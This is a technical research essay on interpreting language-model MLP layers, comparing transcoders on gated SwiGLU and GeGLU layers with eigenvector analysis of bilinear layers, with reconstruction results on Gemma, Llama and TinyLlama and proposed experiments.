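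A more serious worry is that a few eigenvectors can still involve many interactions between features, because squaring the projection onto one eigenvector multiplies together every pair of features that overlap with it. An SAE with 2,048 latents on the input side has about 2.1 million possible pairs for every output latent, counting each latent paired with itself. If 30 latents are active on a token, 465 of those pairs contribute.

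Eigenvectors can also mix unrelated computations. Suppose the output along $r$ is $ab + cd$, two separate AND-like products of four perpendicular features. Then $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(c+d)/\sqrt2$ are both eigenvectors with eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$, but so is any mixture of them, such as $(a+b+c+d)/2$, so the decomposition doesn't single out the pair that separates the two products. Products of different strengths would remove this ambiguity, but eigenvectors would still be perpendicular, which features in superposition are not.

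Pearce and colleagues concede that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to represent a single concept, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be orthogonal to cause harm when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest learning a sparse dictionary for the tensor, which would remove that requirement. The evidence that interactions are sparse comes mostly from the negation circuit, whose largest interactions far exceed the typical spread of 0.004. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Weight-Based Decomposition*, refers to "sparsely interacting eigenvectors" but describes its experiments on shallow classifiers and small language models as preliminary.

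Research that breaks up the weights of ordinary models runs into the same issue. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits an MLP's up projection into parts and estimates how often two parts drive the same neurons together. The fewer strong interactions between different parts, the easier it should be to describe the layer part by part. The estimate doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output, so even if many parts interact, only a few of the interactions might affect the output much.

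### Small models, and what it costs to make them bilinear

The largest language model in these experiments has 335 million parameters, about a twenty-fourth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and the clearest circuit comes from a model with a tenth as many as that. Pearce and colleagues write that their work makes weight-based interpretability viable "even for large language models", which goes beyond what they tested. Larger models have wider residual streams and more features per layer, and it is unknown whether two eigenvectors still predict a typical output latent in those models.

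The method also requires a bilinear layer, which Pearce and colleagues argue sacrifices little performance. They trained 6-layer models on the children's stories with three kinds of MLP. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. After the same training time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336 respectively, because the bilinear layers run faster. Pearce and colleagues note that this result depends on the software, so a faster implementation of SwiGLU could change it.

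Sharkey noted that the best evidence for the performance of bilinear layers, Shazeer's comparison, comes from models of about 120 million parameters, and that nobody knew whether the result would hold at larger scale. The experiments on children's stories use an even smaller model. A developer who used bilinear layers in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would risk lower quality to make the model easier to analyze, and the developers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen have all kept the activation function. Pearce and colleagues therefore also tried to remove it from a finished SwiGLU model by further training.

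## Whether gating causes the reconstruction gap on Gemma and Llama

Replacing transcoders with bilinear layers makes most sense if transcoders approximate products poorly. The suspicion that they do goes back to a 2024 appendix by Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained hundreds of SAEs on the Gemma 2 models and one suite of transcoders on the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs of the MLP output did. The appendix shows this as curves for layers throughout the model and gives no single number for the difference. Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good as SAEs, but on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, which all have ungated layers.

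This result comes from one model and is based on loss, which can rank replacements differently from FVU, so it doesn't show that transcoders fail on gated models in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that researchers came to prefer transcoders partly because they reach lower KL than MLP-output SAEs at similar FVU. Both observations can be true, since a transcoder may need more active latents than an SAE to reach the same FVU, and would then do worse at equal L0.

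### Four possible causes

Lieberum and colleagues listed four possible causes and didn't report a test of any of them:

- Transcoders may scale worse than SAEs to larger models or modern architectures. Gated MLPs are their example of a modern feature that GPT-2 small lacks.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- Their own transcoder code may contain errors, or the SAE code that Dunefsky and colleagues used may.
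- Other training details may help SAEs more. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and did nothing to revive latents that had stopped firing, so their SAEs were unlike later ones.

The first item combines model size with gating. Size is less likely than gating to cause the gap, because Dunefsky and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and the transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with size. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as the largest of these.

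Implementation errors are hard to rule out and can have large effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a public skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B whose release doesn't state its activation function. Its FVU was 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with a plain ReLU, which is hardly better than always predicting the average output. An error that large is easy to notice, but a smaller one could be mistaken for a property of the model.

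Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so better SAE training might also reverse their ranking of transcoders and SAEs on any model, gated or not.

### How Google trained the Gemma 2 transcoders

Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to the residual stream before the MLP reads it. Lieberum and colleagues moved RMSNorm's learned weights, $\gamma$, into the MLP's input matrices, a step called weight folding:

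$$W_{\text{gate}}\,(\gamma \odot \hat x) = \big(W_{\text{gate}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat x$$

Here $\hat x$ is the vector after RMSNorm has divided it by its root mean square. The same folding applies to $W_{\text{up}}$ and doesn't change the layer's output. The transcoder takes $\hat x$ as input, and its length is always $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ in this model. Loading these transcoders without folding the weights gives them the wrong input, so the appendix includes code for the folding.

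They trained the transcoders exactly like their MLP SAEs except for two changes, both made because a transcoder's input and output are in different spaces. They initialized the encoder randomly and independently of the decoder, instead of as its transpose, and they didn't subtract the decoder bias from the input.

Scaling may have mattered too. The SAE activations were divided by a constant that gave them a mean squared length of 1, so that the same training settings would work across layers. The transcoder inputs and outputs were both divided by 48, which fixes the length of the input at 1 but lets the size of the output vary from layer to layer. Settings that suited the SAEs may therefore have suited some transcoders less well.

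When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized transcoder encoders with the directions of real neurons, training reached the same loss faster than with random initialization and left fewer latents that never fire. The final loss was about the same, so random initialization probably hurts most when training is short or many latents die.

### An SAE has the easier task

There is still good reason to expect gating to matter in this comparison. Suppose a gated neuron writes along $w$, and nothing else in the layer does. An SAE reads the layer's output, where the neuron's activation appears directly along $w$, so two latents, one for each sign, reproduce it exactly. A transcoder reads only the layer's input, so it has to compute $\sigma(g)\,u$, and the error of a pair of ReLU latents can be 16% of the largest product.

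One transcoder latent with the same weights as an ungated ReLU neuron copies it exactly, so the difference between transcoders and SAEs disappears for these neurons. If layers behaved like isolated neurons, transcoders would match SAEs on GPT-2 and lose to them on Gemma, which is the pattern the two papers found.

A layer has thousands of neurons, so a transcoder with a few dozen active latents can't copy them all. An SAE can merge neurons that write in similar directions into one latent, whatever combination of inputs activated them. A transcoder can do this only if one linear function of the input predicts their total. SAEs could therefore have an advantage on ungated layers too.

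In the skip transcoder experiments, plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs. The only model with plain transcoders in those experiments was Pythia 160M, which has no gated MLPs. This is some evidence that a gap can appear without gates, although gates may still affect its size.

The evidence for Llama is even weaker, because those experiments compared SAEs only with skip transcoders, and Oldfield and colleagues compared transcoders with their mixture of decoders.

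### Separating sparsity from the missing product

A transcoder differs from a gated layer in two ways. Only a few dozen of its units are active on each token, and its units can't multiply. To find out how much error each difference causes, a researcher would need four replacements for the same layer:

| | Units that multiply | Units that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | GeGLU students of a Gemma 3 4B layer: FVU 0.023 at full width, 0.152 at one eighth | No figure |
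| Sparse | Strongest neurons with a fitted linear map: higher FVU than transcoders, lower KL | Transcoders for another layer of Gemma 3 4B: FVU 0.16 to 0.17 with 47 to 64 active latents |

The sparse replacement made of neurons keeps the products exact, yet its FVU is higher than a transcoder's, even with the fitted map. Sparsity can therefore produce errors as large as a transcoder's without any error in the products.

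This doesn't show that sparsity explains the transcoder's error, because neurons are probably not the best sparse units that multiply. A dictionary of learned gated units might have a much lower FVU at the same L0. The mixtures of linear transforms on Claude 3.5 Haiku are some evidence for this, but that model's MLP layers appear to be ungated, and each transform is much larger than a latent.

To make the neurons more flexible, Shabalin and Piotrowski added a learned rank-one term to each one, on top of the linear map and a linear path from the input. The term switches on with its neuron and has separate weights for positive and negative activations. FVU improved slightly or not at all, and KL stayed about the same.

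KL gives the opposite ranking, but the fitted map, unlike the transcoders, was trained partly on KL. The sparse half of the table therefore gives no clean estimate of how much leaving out the product worsens the approximation.

### Copying a GeGLU layer into GeGLU layers

The dense gated replacements come from a distillation experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski. They trained new GeGLU layers (the students) to predict the output of the 10,240-neuron MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B (the teacher) from its input. The students had 10,240, 5,120, 2,560 or 1,280 neurons. Each trained on squared error with no sparsity penalty for 80,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 330 million tokens.

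They then counted how many teacher neurons had a close match in the student, with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the input and the output directions:

| Student neurons | Share of teacher neurons matched |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.023 for the widest student and 0.152 for the narrowest. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the widest student matched 52.2% of the teacher's neurons.

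The widest student has the teacher's architecture and width, so copying the teacher's weights would give an FVU of 0. Its FVU of 0.023 is therefore entirely training error, since the student includes the gating product and has no limit on active units. Transcoders are probably harder to train than these students, so their training error may be larger. No one has measured how much larger, but any training error is part of the gap that people attribute to gating.

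The narrowest student has 9.8 million weights and an FVU of 0.152. Google's sparser transcoder for layer 22 of the same model has 1.3 billion weights and an FVU of 0.156. The match is partly luck, because the layers differ and the transcoder predicts the output after an extra normalisation. Still, a small dense layer that can multiply does about as well as a sparse one with over a hundred times as many weights. The student can both multiply and use all of its 1,280 neurons on every token, so the comparison doesn't show which advantage matters more.

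The best predictor of whether a teacher neuron had a match was its activation energy, the mean square of its activation. This energy varies by four orders of magnitude across the layer. It separated matched from unmatched neurons with an AUC of 0.73 in the widest student and 0.94 in the narrowest. A narrower student matches the highest-energy neurons and approximates the rest without matching them individually.

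The student represents some of the unmatched teacher neurons by spreading them across its own neurons. To find them, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the output along a teacher neuron's direction and compared tokens where that neuron is among the layer's 32 strongest with all other tokens. They counted a neuron as represented if the student kept at least 70% of the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of teacher neurons were represented without a match in the weights, and about 9% were represented and had a match.

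One teacher neuron fires on opening parentheses that begin an aside. The student has a neuron that fires on parentheses before citations, but it writes in a different direction, and its effect along the teacher neuron's direction has the wrong sign. Most of the correct effect comes from a student neuron that fires on em dashes, and neurons that fire on commas, newlines and digits also contribute. The teacher's parenthesis neuron is among the 32 strongest on 87 of the 100 tokens where the em-dash neuron fires most strongly.

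When a student's width is limited, some of its units serve several teacher neurons, even if the student can multiply. So a transcoder latent that resembles a blend of several neurons does not necessarily do so because the transcoder can't multiply.

Having more latents than neurons doesn't guarantee that a transcoder will copy the neurons well. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on a layer with 131,584 gated neurons in Qwen 3.5 35B, a mixture-of-experts model. A typical transcoder for such a model has 262,144 latents, almost enough for two per neuron. Only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching latent, or 44.0% when the encoders were initialised at neuron directions. Some of this shortfall could be something other than a training failure, because copying every neuron may not be the best use of the dictionary when 32 latents are active per token.

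### The empty cell

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained no ungated students, so the table has no figure for a dense replacement whose units can't multiply. The simplest way to get one would be to train an ordinary transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with 262,144 latents and no sparsity constraint. It would have 26 ReLU units per neuron, slightly more than the 20 that copy a bilinear neuron to within 1%, though Gemma's neurons are harder to copy because their gates can close.

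If this dense ReLU layer reached an FVU of 0.03, ReLU units could approximate the products well when enough of them are active, and nearly all of a transcoder's error would come from the limit on active latents. If its FVU stayed near 0.12, most of the error would be present even without a sparsity constraint. A result in between would probably mean that the two sources of error interact, since an accurate approximation of a product needs more active latents than a rough one.

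### Normalisation, width and sparsity

Llama and Qwen apply RMSNorm only to the MLP's input, while Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also apply it to the output before adding that to the residual stream. This output normalisation makes each neuron's effect depend on all the others. Suppose a layer has a two-dimensional output and the normalisation's learned weights are 1. If one neuron writes 3 along the first coordinate and nothing else is active, the output $(3, 0)$ becomes $(1.41, 0)$. If another neuron also writes 4 along the second coordinate, the output $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.85, 1.13)$. The first neuron's activation is the same in both cases, but its contribution is 40% smaller in the second.

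Google's MLP SAEs take the output after this normalisation, so the division has already happened. A transcoder that predicts the normalised output has to approximate the division as well, using latents that can only add to its output. Google's Gemma 3 transcoders predict the normalised output, and the Gemma 2 ones probably do too, since their training closely followed that of the SAEs. An ungated layer with the same normalisation would cause the same difficulty.

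Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders for Gemma 3 have higher KL than those for Llama and Qwen at similar L0, and they attribute this to Gemma's extra normalisation. All three families have gated layers, so gating can't explain the difference. But different teams trained these transcoders with different code, so normalisation is only the most likely explanation. Normalisation can also distort comparisons of Jacobians, because at many layers a few neurons or latents line up with its weight vector and dominate the result unless the researcher corrects for this.

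The public transcoders also vary widely in sparsity and size, with 19 to 154 active latents per token and about 2 to 38 latents per neuron. Two transcoders being compared usually differ in language model, L0, width and training method all at once.

The ungated models also differ from one another. Pythia's MLP reads the residual stream from before the attention sublayer, so the two sublayers work in parallel, while GPT-2's MLP reads it after attention. A comparison of GPT-2 small with Gemma 2 2B varies the normalisation, number of layers, training data and residual stream width as well as the gate.

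Google's later release removes some of these differences. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders and SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained each transcoder with and without a linear skip path, which improved FVU at a given L0. They attribute this to the path's extra parameters and its ability to handle the linear part of the layer without using latents.

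This improvement isn't evidence about gating, because ungated layers also have a linear part, and a skip path also helped on Pythia 160M, which is ungated. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the L0 penalty with one that pulls the number of active latents towards a target, and added a penalty on latents that fire very often. A gain over the 2024 suite could come from any of these changes.

They didn't compare their transcoders with MLP-output SAEs, but their release includes both for every layer of all five models, with 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0 values of 10 and 100. Someone could measure the loss increase and FVU for each matched pair without training anything. The results would show whether the 2024 gap persists with newer methods and whether it depends on model size, but they couldn't isolate the effect of gating, since all five models have GeGLU layers.

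### An experiment that would settle it

No study seems to have trained identical transcoders on gated, bilinear and ungated versions of one language model. Pearce and colleagues came closest by comparing bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU models trained on children's stories, but that comparison had no ungated model and they trained no transcoders.

The experiment would use three language models that share their data, depth and residual width and differ only in the MLP, which would be SwiGLU, bilinear or ungated. At the same layer in each model, a researcher would train a transcoder, a skip transcoder and an MLP-output SAE of equal width, at three values of L0 and with three random seeds, for a total of 81 dictionaries per layer. Training each dictionary on 490 million tokens, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for each TopK transcoder, would be a modest project for small models.

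The design needs an SAE because the three models would learn different things, and one model's MLP output may be harder to express sparsely than another's. An SAE measures that difficulty without having to compute the layer, so the comparison between models should use how much worse the transcoder is than the SAE in each one. If, hypothetically, the SAE had an FVU of 0.12 in every model, while the transcoder had 0.14 in the ungated model and 0.20 in the SwiGLU model, the gap would be 0.02 without gates and 0.08 with them, so gating would account for 0.06.

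The bilinear model would separate the effect of the product from the effect of the gate's ability to shut. If its reconstruction gap were as large as SwiGLU's, the product would be responsible. If its gap were closer to the ungated model's, most of SwiGLU's gap would come from the gate shutting.

At equal parameter counts, a gated layer has a third fewer neurons than an ungated one, so a transcoder of fixed width has 1.5 times as many latents per neuron in the gated model. The researcher would therefore need to repeat some runs with the same number of latents per neuron in both models. A second set of models with Gemma's extra normalisation would show how much of the gap on Gemma comes from that step, and whether its effect is larger when the layer is also gated.

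## Whether bilinear weight analysis carries over to SwiGLU and GeGLU

The eigenvector method is exact for bilinear layers because they have no activation function. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all have an activation function $\sigma$, so applying the method to their weights ignores it. A little algebra gives the resulting error for a single neuron.

### A bilinear neuron with a soft gate

SiLU is $g$ times $\text{sigmoid}(g)$, and GELU is $g$ times $\Phi(g)$. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is therefore exactly

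$$a = \text{sigmoid}(g)\cdot(g\,u)$$

and a GeGLU neuron's is $\Phi(g)\cdot(g\,u)$. The product in brackets is what a bilinear neuron with the same weights would output. The factor in front lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gate value. The post by guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, starts from the same factorisation and suggests that bilinear methods may work on SwiGLU weights as they are, with a warning that none of its claims are tested.

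The table gives the factor at several gate values and the activations that follow when $u = 3$.

| $g$ | $\text{sigmoid}(g)$ | $\Phi(g)$ | Bilinear | SwiGLU | GeGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | −12 | −0.22 | about 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | −3 | −0.81 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 6 | 5.28 | 5.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 12 | 11.78 | 12.00 |

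When the gate is open, the bilinear value is larger in magnitude than the SwiGLU value by at most $0.28\,|u|$, so the relative error shrinks as $g$ grows and is about 2% at $g = 4$. When the gate is closed, the error grows with $|g|$, and at $g = -4$ the bilinear reading gives a large negative activation where the real neuron has almost none. The reading therefore works for strongly active neurons, whose gates are nearly always open, but fails for neurons that the gate has switched off.

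GELU's factor changes faster than SiLU's, so when the gate is open, the bilinear reading is more accurate for Gemma than for Llama at the same gate value. SiLU is the function $\text{Swish}_\beta(g) = g\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta g)$ with sharpness $\beta = 1$, and *Weight-Based Decomposition* approximates GELU with the same function at $\beta = 1.702$.

Near $g = 0$ the factor is about ½, so the neuron is again close to bilinear, with half the weight. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, expand gated neurons around zero in this way. For SwiGLU the expansion is

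$$a = \tfrac12\,g u + \tfrac14\,g^2 u - \tfrac1{48}\,g^4 u + \cdots$$

The $g^2 u$ term multiplies three projections of the input, so a SwiGLU layer contains interactions among three features, which a bilinear layer can't have. The series converges only for $|g| < \pi$, so it can't describe the neuron at $g = 4$, where the plain product $gu$ is nearly right.

### What closed gates do to the interaction matrix

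An interaction matrix adds up all the neurons in a layer, including those whose gates are closed on the current token. The exact version for a SwiGLU layer and an output direction $r$ is

$$r \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = x^{\top} Q(x)\,x, \qquad Q(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \text{sigmoid}(g_i)\,(r \cdot w_i)\left(w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^{\top} + w_{\text{up},i}\,w_{\text{gate},i}^{\top}\right)$$

This matrix and its eigenvectors change with the input. With a ReLU gate, the factor is 0 or 1, so each pattern of open gates has one fixed matrix. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes such a layer as piecewise quadratic, whereas an ungated ReLU layer is piecewise linear. The eigenvector method is exact within one piece, but a layer with 14,336 neurons, like those in Llama 3.1 8B, has far too many pieces to examine one at a time.

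The matrix computed from the weights alone can be badly wrong. Take the two neurons from the bilinear example, one computing $(p+q)^2$ and the other $(p-q)^2$ with the opposite output direction. Their interaction matrix is that of $4pq$. Now put a ReLU gate on each:

| $p$ | $q$ | Open gates | Gated layer | $4pq$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | both | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | only $p+q$ | 9 | 8 |
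| 1 | −2 | only $p-q$ | −9 | −8 |
| −2 | −1 | neither | 0 | 8 |

The squares cancel only when both gates are open. In the last row, the matrix predicts a strong output, but the layer outputs almost nothing. If $p$ and $q$ are never negative on real text, that row never occurs and $4pq$ is a fair summary. The error therefore depends on the inputs the layer receives.

Some pairs of gated neurons compute exact products. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that a SwiGLU pair with inputs $x$ and $-x$ sums to exactly $x^2$, because $\sigma(g) - \sigma(-g) = g$. If two neurons in a trained layer have opposite gate rows, equal up rows and opposite output directions, the activation function cancels and the bilinear analysis is exact for that pair. One could count such pairs in Llama or Gemma from the weights alone.

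For a single token, a researcher can hold each factor at its current value and analyze $Q(x)$ as if it were fixed. Arora and colleagues similarly froze the sigmoid factor to trace circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which rewrites a whole transformer as one tensor that depends on the input. Each of these descriptions covers only one input, whereas the bilinear method is appealing because one set of eigenvectors covers all inputs.

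A compromise would be to average the gate factors over the tokens on which one output latent fires. If the relevant gate inputs all stay between 1 and 4 on those tokens, a constant factor of 0.86 is off by at most 18%. The resulting matrix would be fixed for that latent, but computing it would require data. This would work only if much the same gates are open each time the latent fires, which a researcher could check from recorded activations.

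### The best quadratic instead of the plain product

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to get a quadratic function from a gated layer without dropping the gate. It derives formulas for the linear or quadratic function that best matches an MLP or a gated layer when its inputs are Gaussian. The formulas need only the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs. The quadratic's eigenvectors can be analyzed like a bilinear layer's, and its error can be measured by FVU, like a transcoder's.

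They tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies MNIST digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. To test the linear approximation, they removed the four directions it relied on most from every image, and the real network's accuracy fell below 50%. They modelled realistic inputs as a mixture of Gaussians, but the exact quadratic formula took too much computation for these inputs, so they fitted the quadratic for simpler inputs and then trained it further on samples.

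A gated neuron is a harder case. Suppose its gate is a ReLU, and that $g$ and $u$ are independent Gaussians that average zero. The FVU of three approximations is then:

| Approximation | FVU |
|---|---|
| $g u$ (the gate ignored) | 1.00 |
| $\tfrac12 g u$ | 0.50 |
| $\tfrac12 g u$ plus the best multiple of $u$ | 0.18 |

Removing the gate's activation function leaves a product of two linear functions, which approximates the neuron no better than always predicting zero. The product is exact on the half of inputs where the gate is open, but its errors on the other half give a mean squared error equal to the neuron's variance. The best quadratic approximation halves the product and adds a linear term, which recovers 82% of the variance.

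Quadratics fit neurons much worse when their gates rarely open. If the average of $g$ is low enough that the gate opens on 5% of inputs, the best quadratic has an FVU of 0.81, and the plain product has an FVU above 200. A pair of ReLU latents can copy such a neuron exactly if its gate takes the same value whenever it is open. ReLU latents are least accurate when both factors vary widely, whereas quadratics are least accurate when the gate acts as a switch that rarely turns on. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so these figures indicate the size of the problem but don't predict the FVU of a Llama layer.

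### Removing the gate from TinyLlama

*Weight-Based Decomposition* changes the model so that the analysis applies. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg finetuned TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model with 22 layers pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, into a bilinear model on a single graphics card. Setting Swish's $\beta$ to 0 makes its sigmoid factor ½ everywhere, leaving the linear function $g/2$. They reached the same loss whether they set $\beta$ to 0 at the start or lowered it gradually from 1 over the run.

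| Version of TinyLlama | Finetuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, as released | none | 2.559 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |
| SwiGLU, finetuned | 105 million | 2.294 |

The bilinear model ended with a lower loss than the original, but this is a poor measure of how much removing the gate hurts performance. Finetuning on FineWeb, a web dataset that differs from TinyLlama's pretraining data, improved the SwiGLU model even more. At 105 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the finetuned SwiGLU model's, which means its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 17% higher. After 500 million tokens, the gap to the same SwiGLU model was 0.060, or about 6%. The SwiGLU model had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million.

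In a later run, Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0 over the first 120 million of 400 million tokens and compared the result with a SwiGLU model finetuned for just as long. The gap was about 0.05 and still shrinking. They had tried only one schedule and expected a better one to reduce the gap.

Setting $\beta$ to 0 greatly disrupts each neuron. With $u = 3$, it cuts the activation from 11.8 to 6 at $g = 4$ and changes it from $-0.2$ to $-6$ at $g = -4$. The model still recovered from most of the damage with far less than 0.1% of its pretraining tokens, so a closed gate can't be essential to most of what it does.

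But *Weight-Based Decomposition* warns that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and recommends using and studying the bilinear version itself. The converted TinyLlama's eigenvectors therefore may not describe the released model. Neither paper reports eigenvectors for the converted model, so the largest bilinear language model with an eigenvector analysis is still the one with 335 million parameters.

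### How much performance a bilinear layer costs

Bilinear models have to perform well if people are to use them and not just study them. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, the bilinear layer's perplexity was 1.2% higher than SwiGLU's, 1.5% higher than GeGLU's and 0.3% higher than ReGLU's. After further training on language-understanding benchmarks, the order depended on the task. The bilinear model averaged 73.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmarks, against 74.6 for SwiGLU and 74.0 for GeGLU, but on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD it gave slightly more exactly correct answers than either. Earlier repeat runs had varied by about 0.4 points on SuperGLUE, so most of these differences could be noise.

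The post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports a somewhat larger and more recent test, using 500-million-parameter models trained on FineWeb. A model with bilinear MLPs and a modified attention mechanism needed about 4% more batches of data to match the loss of the standard design. After caveats, the author estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. Because the attention changed too, the 4% doesn't measure the effect of the bilinear MLPs alone.

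These results and the TinyLlama runs all suggest a small penalty, but none comes from a model above 1.1 billion parameters, so Sharkey's question about larger models remains open.

### An activation that never shuts

One proposal is to keep an activation function but choose it so that the weight analysis survives. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), by Abohwo and Mosen, proposes Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), which in the version they tested is

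$$\sigma(g) = \frac{g - 0.01\,\text{sgn}(g)}{1 + 0.5\,|g|}$$

where $\text{sgn}(g)$ is the sign of $g$. SiLU shrinks large negative gate values almost to zero. SQS gives $g$ and $-g$ outputs of equal size and opposite sign, so a strongly negative $g$ doesn't silence the neuron. It also levels off at 2, which keeps very large gate values from dominating.

For SQS, the factor $\sigma(g)/g$ multiplies the bilinear product. It is 0.66 at $g = \pm1$, 0.50 at $\pm2$ and 0.33 at $\pm4$. SQS therefore deviates most from the product when the gate value is large, the reverse of SwiGLU with an open gate. At $g = 4$ the bilinear approximation is three times the true activation, but it has the right sign except when $|g|$ is below 0.01.

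Abohwo and Mosen compared gated layers with SQS, ReLU, GELU, SiLU and no activation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, SQS reached 86.2% accuracy, against 84.6% for the bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On MNIST all the networks were within 0.2 points of each other. The only language test was a 4-layer model of children's stories with a width of 128:

| Gate | Final loss |
|---|---|
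| SQS | 1.9020 |
| ReLU | 1.9021 |
| SwiGLU | 1.9042 |
| GELU | 1.9061 |
| Bilinear | 1.9065 |

SQS has the lowest loss, but the losses in the table differ by at most 0.0045. A model this small has almost no performance gap to close, so the result can't show that SQS would close one in a larger model.

The evidence on interpretability comes only from the image classifiers. Abohwo and Mosen computed eigenvectors from the SQS network's weights, ignoring the activation, and compared them with a bilinear network's. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 and none fell below 0.5, which shows that the two networks learned similar directions. They don't report how well the eigenvectors predict the SQS layer's outputs. Because the factor varies from 0.66 to 0.33, the predicted sizes could be well off even if every direction is right.

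### Transcoders and weight analysis side by side

| | Transcoder on a gated layer | Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer |
|---|---|---|
| What it approximates | The layer's whole output | The output along one direction, and only once the researcher drops eigenvectors |
| Where the error shows | FVU, KL, Jacobian alignment | The size of the dropped eigenvalues, plus the error of any SAE that supplied the direction |
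| Where the units come from | Training a second network | The weights, for a chosen output direction |
| Dependence on a data sample | At every stage | Only through the choice of direction |
| Largest language model | Gemma 3 27B, among models of published size | 335 million parameters |
| What it shows about a product of two features | Latents for common combinations, or copies of the neurons involved | The rule itself, which holds at any strength |

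The last row is the main appeal of weight analysis, and a theorem by Arefin and colleagues shows how compact that rule can be. The smallest number of bilinear neurons that can produce a given interaction matrix is its number of positive eigenvalues or its number of negative ones, whichever is larger. If only the two dominant eigenvalues of the "not" circuit are kept, 0.62 and $-0.66$, one neuron is enough. A transcoder has separate latents for the same circuit, and a researcher would have to notice that they belong to one multiplication.

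The scale row favours transcoders by a factor of about 80 in parameters, but anyone can train a transcoder on a released Gemma or Llama model, while the eigenvector method needs a model built or converted for it. The eigenvector method has some error on unmodified SwiGLU weights even if the researcher keeps every eigenvector.

### Putting both on one scale

A low FVU on Gemma can't be compared directly with a high correlation on a bilinear model. FVU measures error in the layer's entire output on all tokens, while each eigenvector correlation that Pearce and colleagues report covers one output latent, and only the tokens where that latent is active. Correlation also ignores scale. If a latent's true activations are 1, 2 and 3 and the eigenvectors predict 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the FVU is 7, far worse than the 1 from always guessing the average. The correlation also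 leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which any full account of the layer has to include.

Bilinear weight analysis can be compared with transcoders by using its eigenvectors to predict the layer's whole output. Each latent of an SAE on the layer's output has an encoder direction, which gives an interaction matrix. The top few eigenvectors of that matrix predict the latent's activation from the layer's input. Keeping the 30 largest predictions and multiplying them by the SAE's decoder directions then predicts the layer's output. The result is a transcoder with squared projections in its encoder, so it can be evaluated with FVU, KL and Jacobian alignment.

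TinyLlama would be a good place to try this, because it exists in a SwiGLU and a bilinear version of the same size. For a middle layer of each version, finetuned on the same text, a researcher would:

1. train an SAE on the MLP output and an ordinary transcoder, both with 30 active latents per token;
2. build the quadratic replacement from the SAE and the layer's weights, with two eigenvectors per latent, and again with all of them;
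3. measure all the replacements on the same held-out tokens.

A quadratic latent with two eigenvectors stores three vectors, while a transcoder latent stores two, so the transcoder should also have 1.5 times as many latents in a fair comparison.

With all eigenvectors kept, the quadratic replacement of the bilinear layer has exactly the SAE's error, so any error beyond the SAE's on the SwiGLU layer comes from ignoring the gate. Suppose, for illustration, that the SAE has an FVU of 0.15 in both versions, and the quadratic replacement has 0.15 on the bilinear layer and 0.45 on the SwiGLU layer. Ignoring the gate would then add 0.30 to the FVU, and a transcoder with an FVU of 0.20 would approximate the SwiGLU layer better than the quadratic replacement, even though it computes no products. The researcher could then repeat the SwiGLU measurement with averaged gate factors, or with the best quadratic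 from Belrose and Rigg's formulas, to see how much of the 0.30 a better choice of matrix removes.

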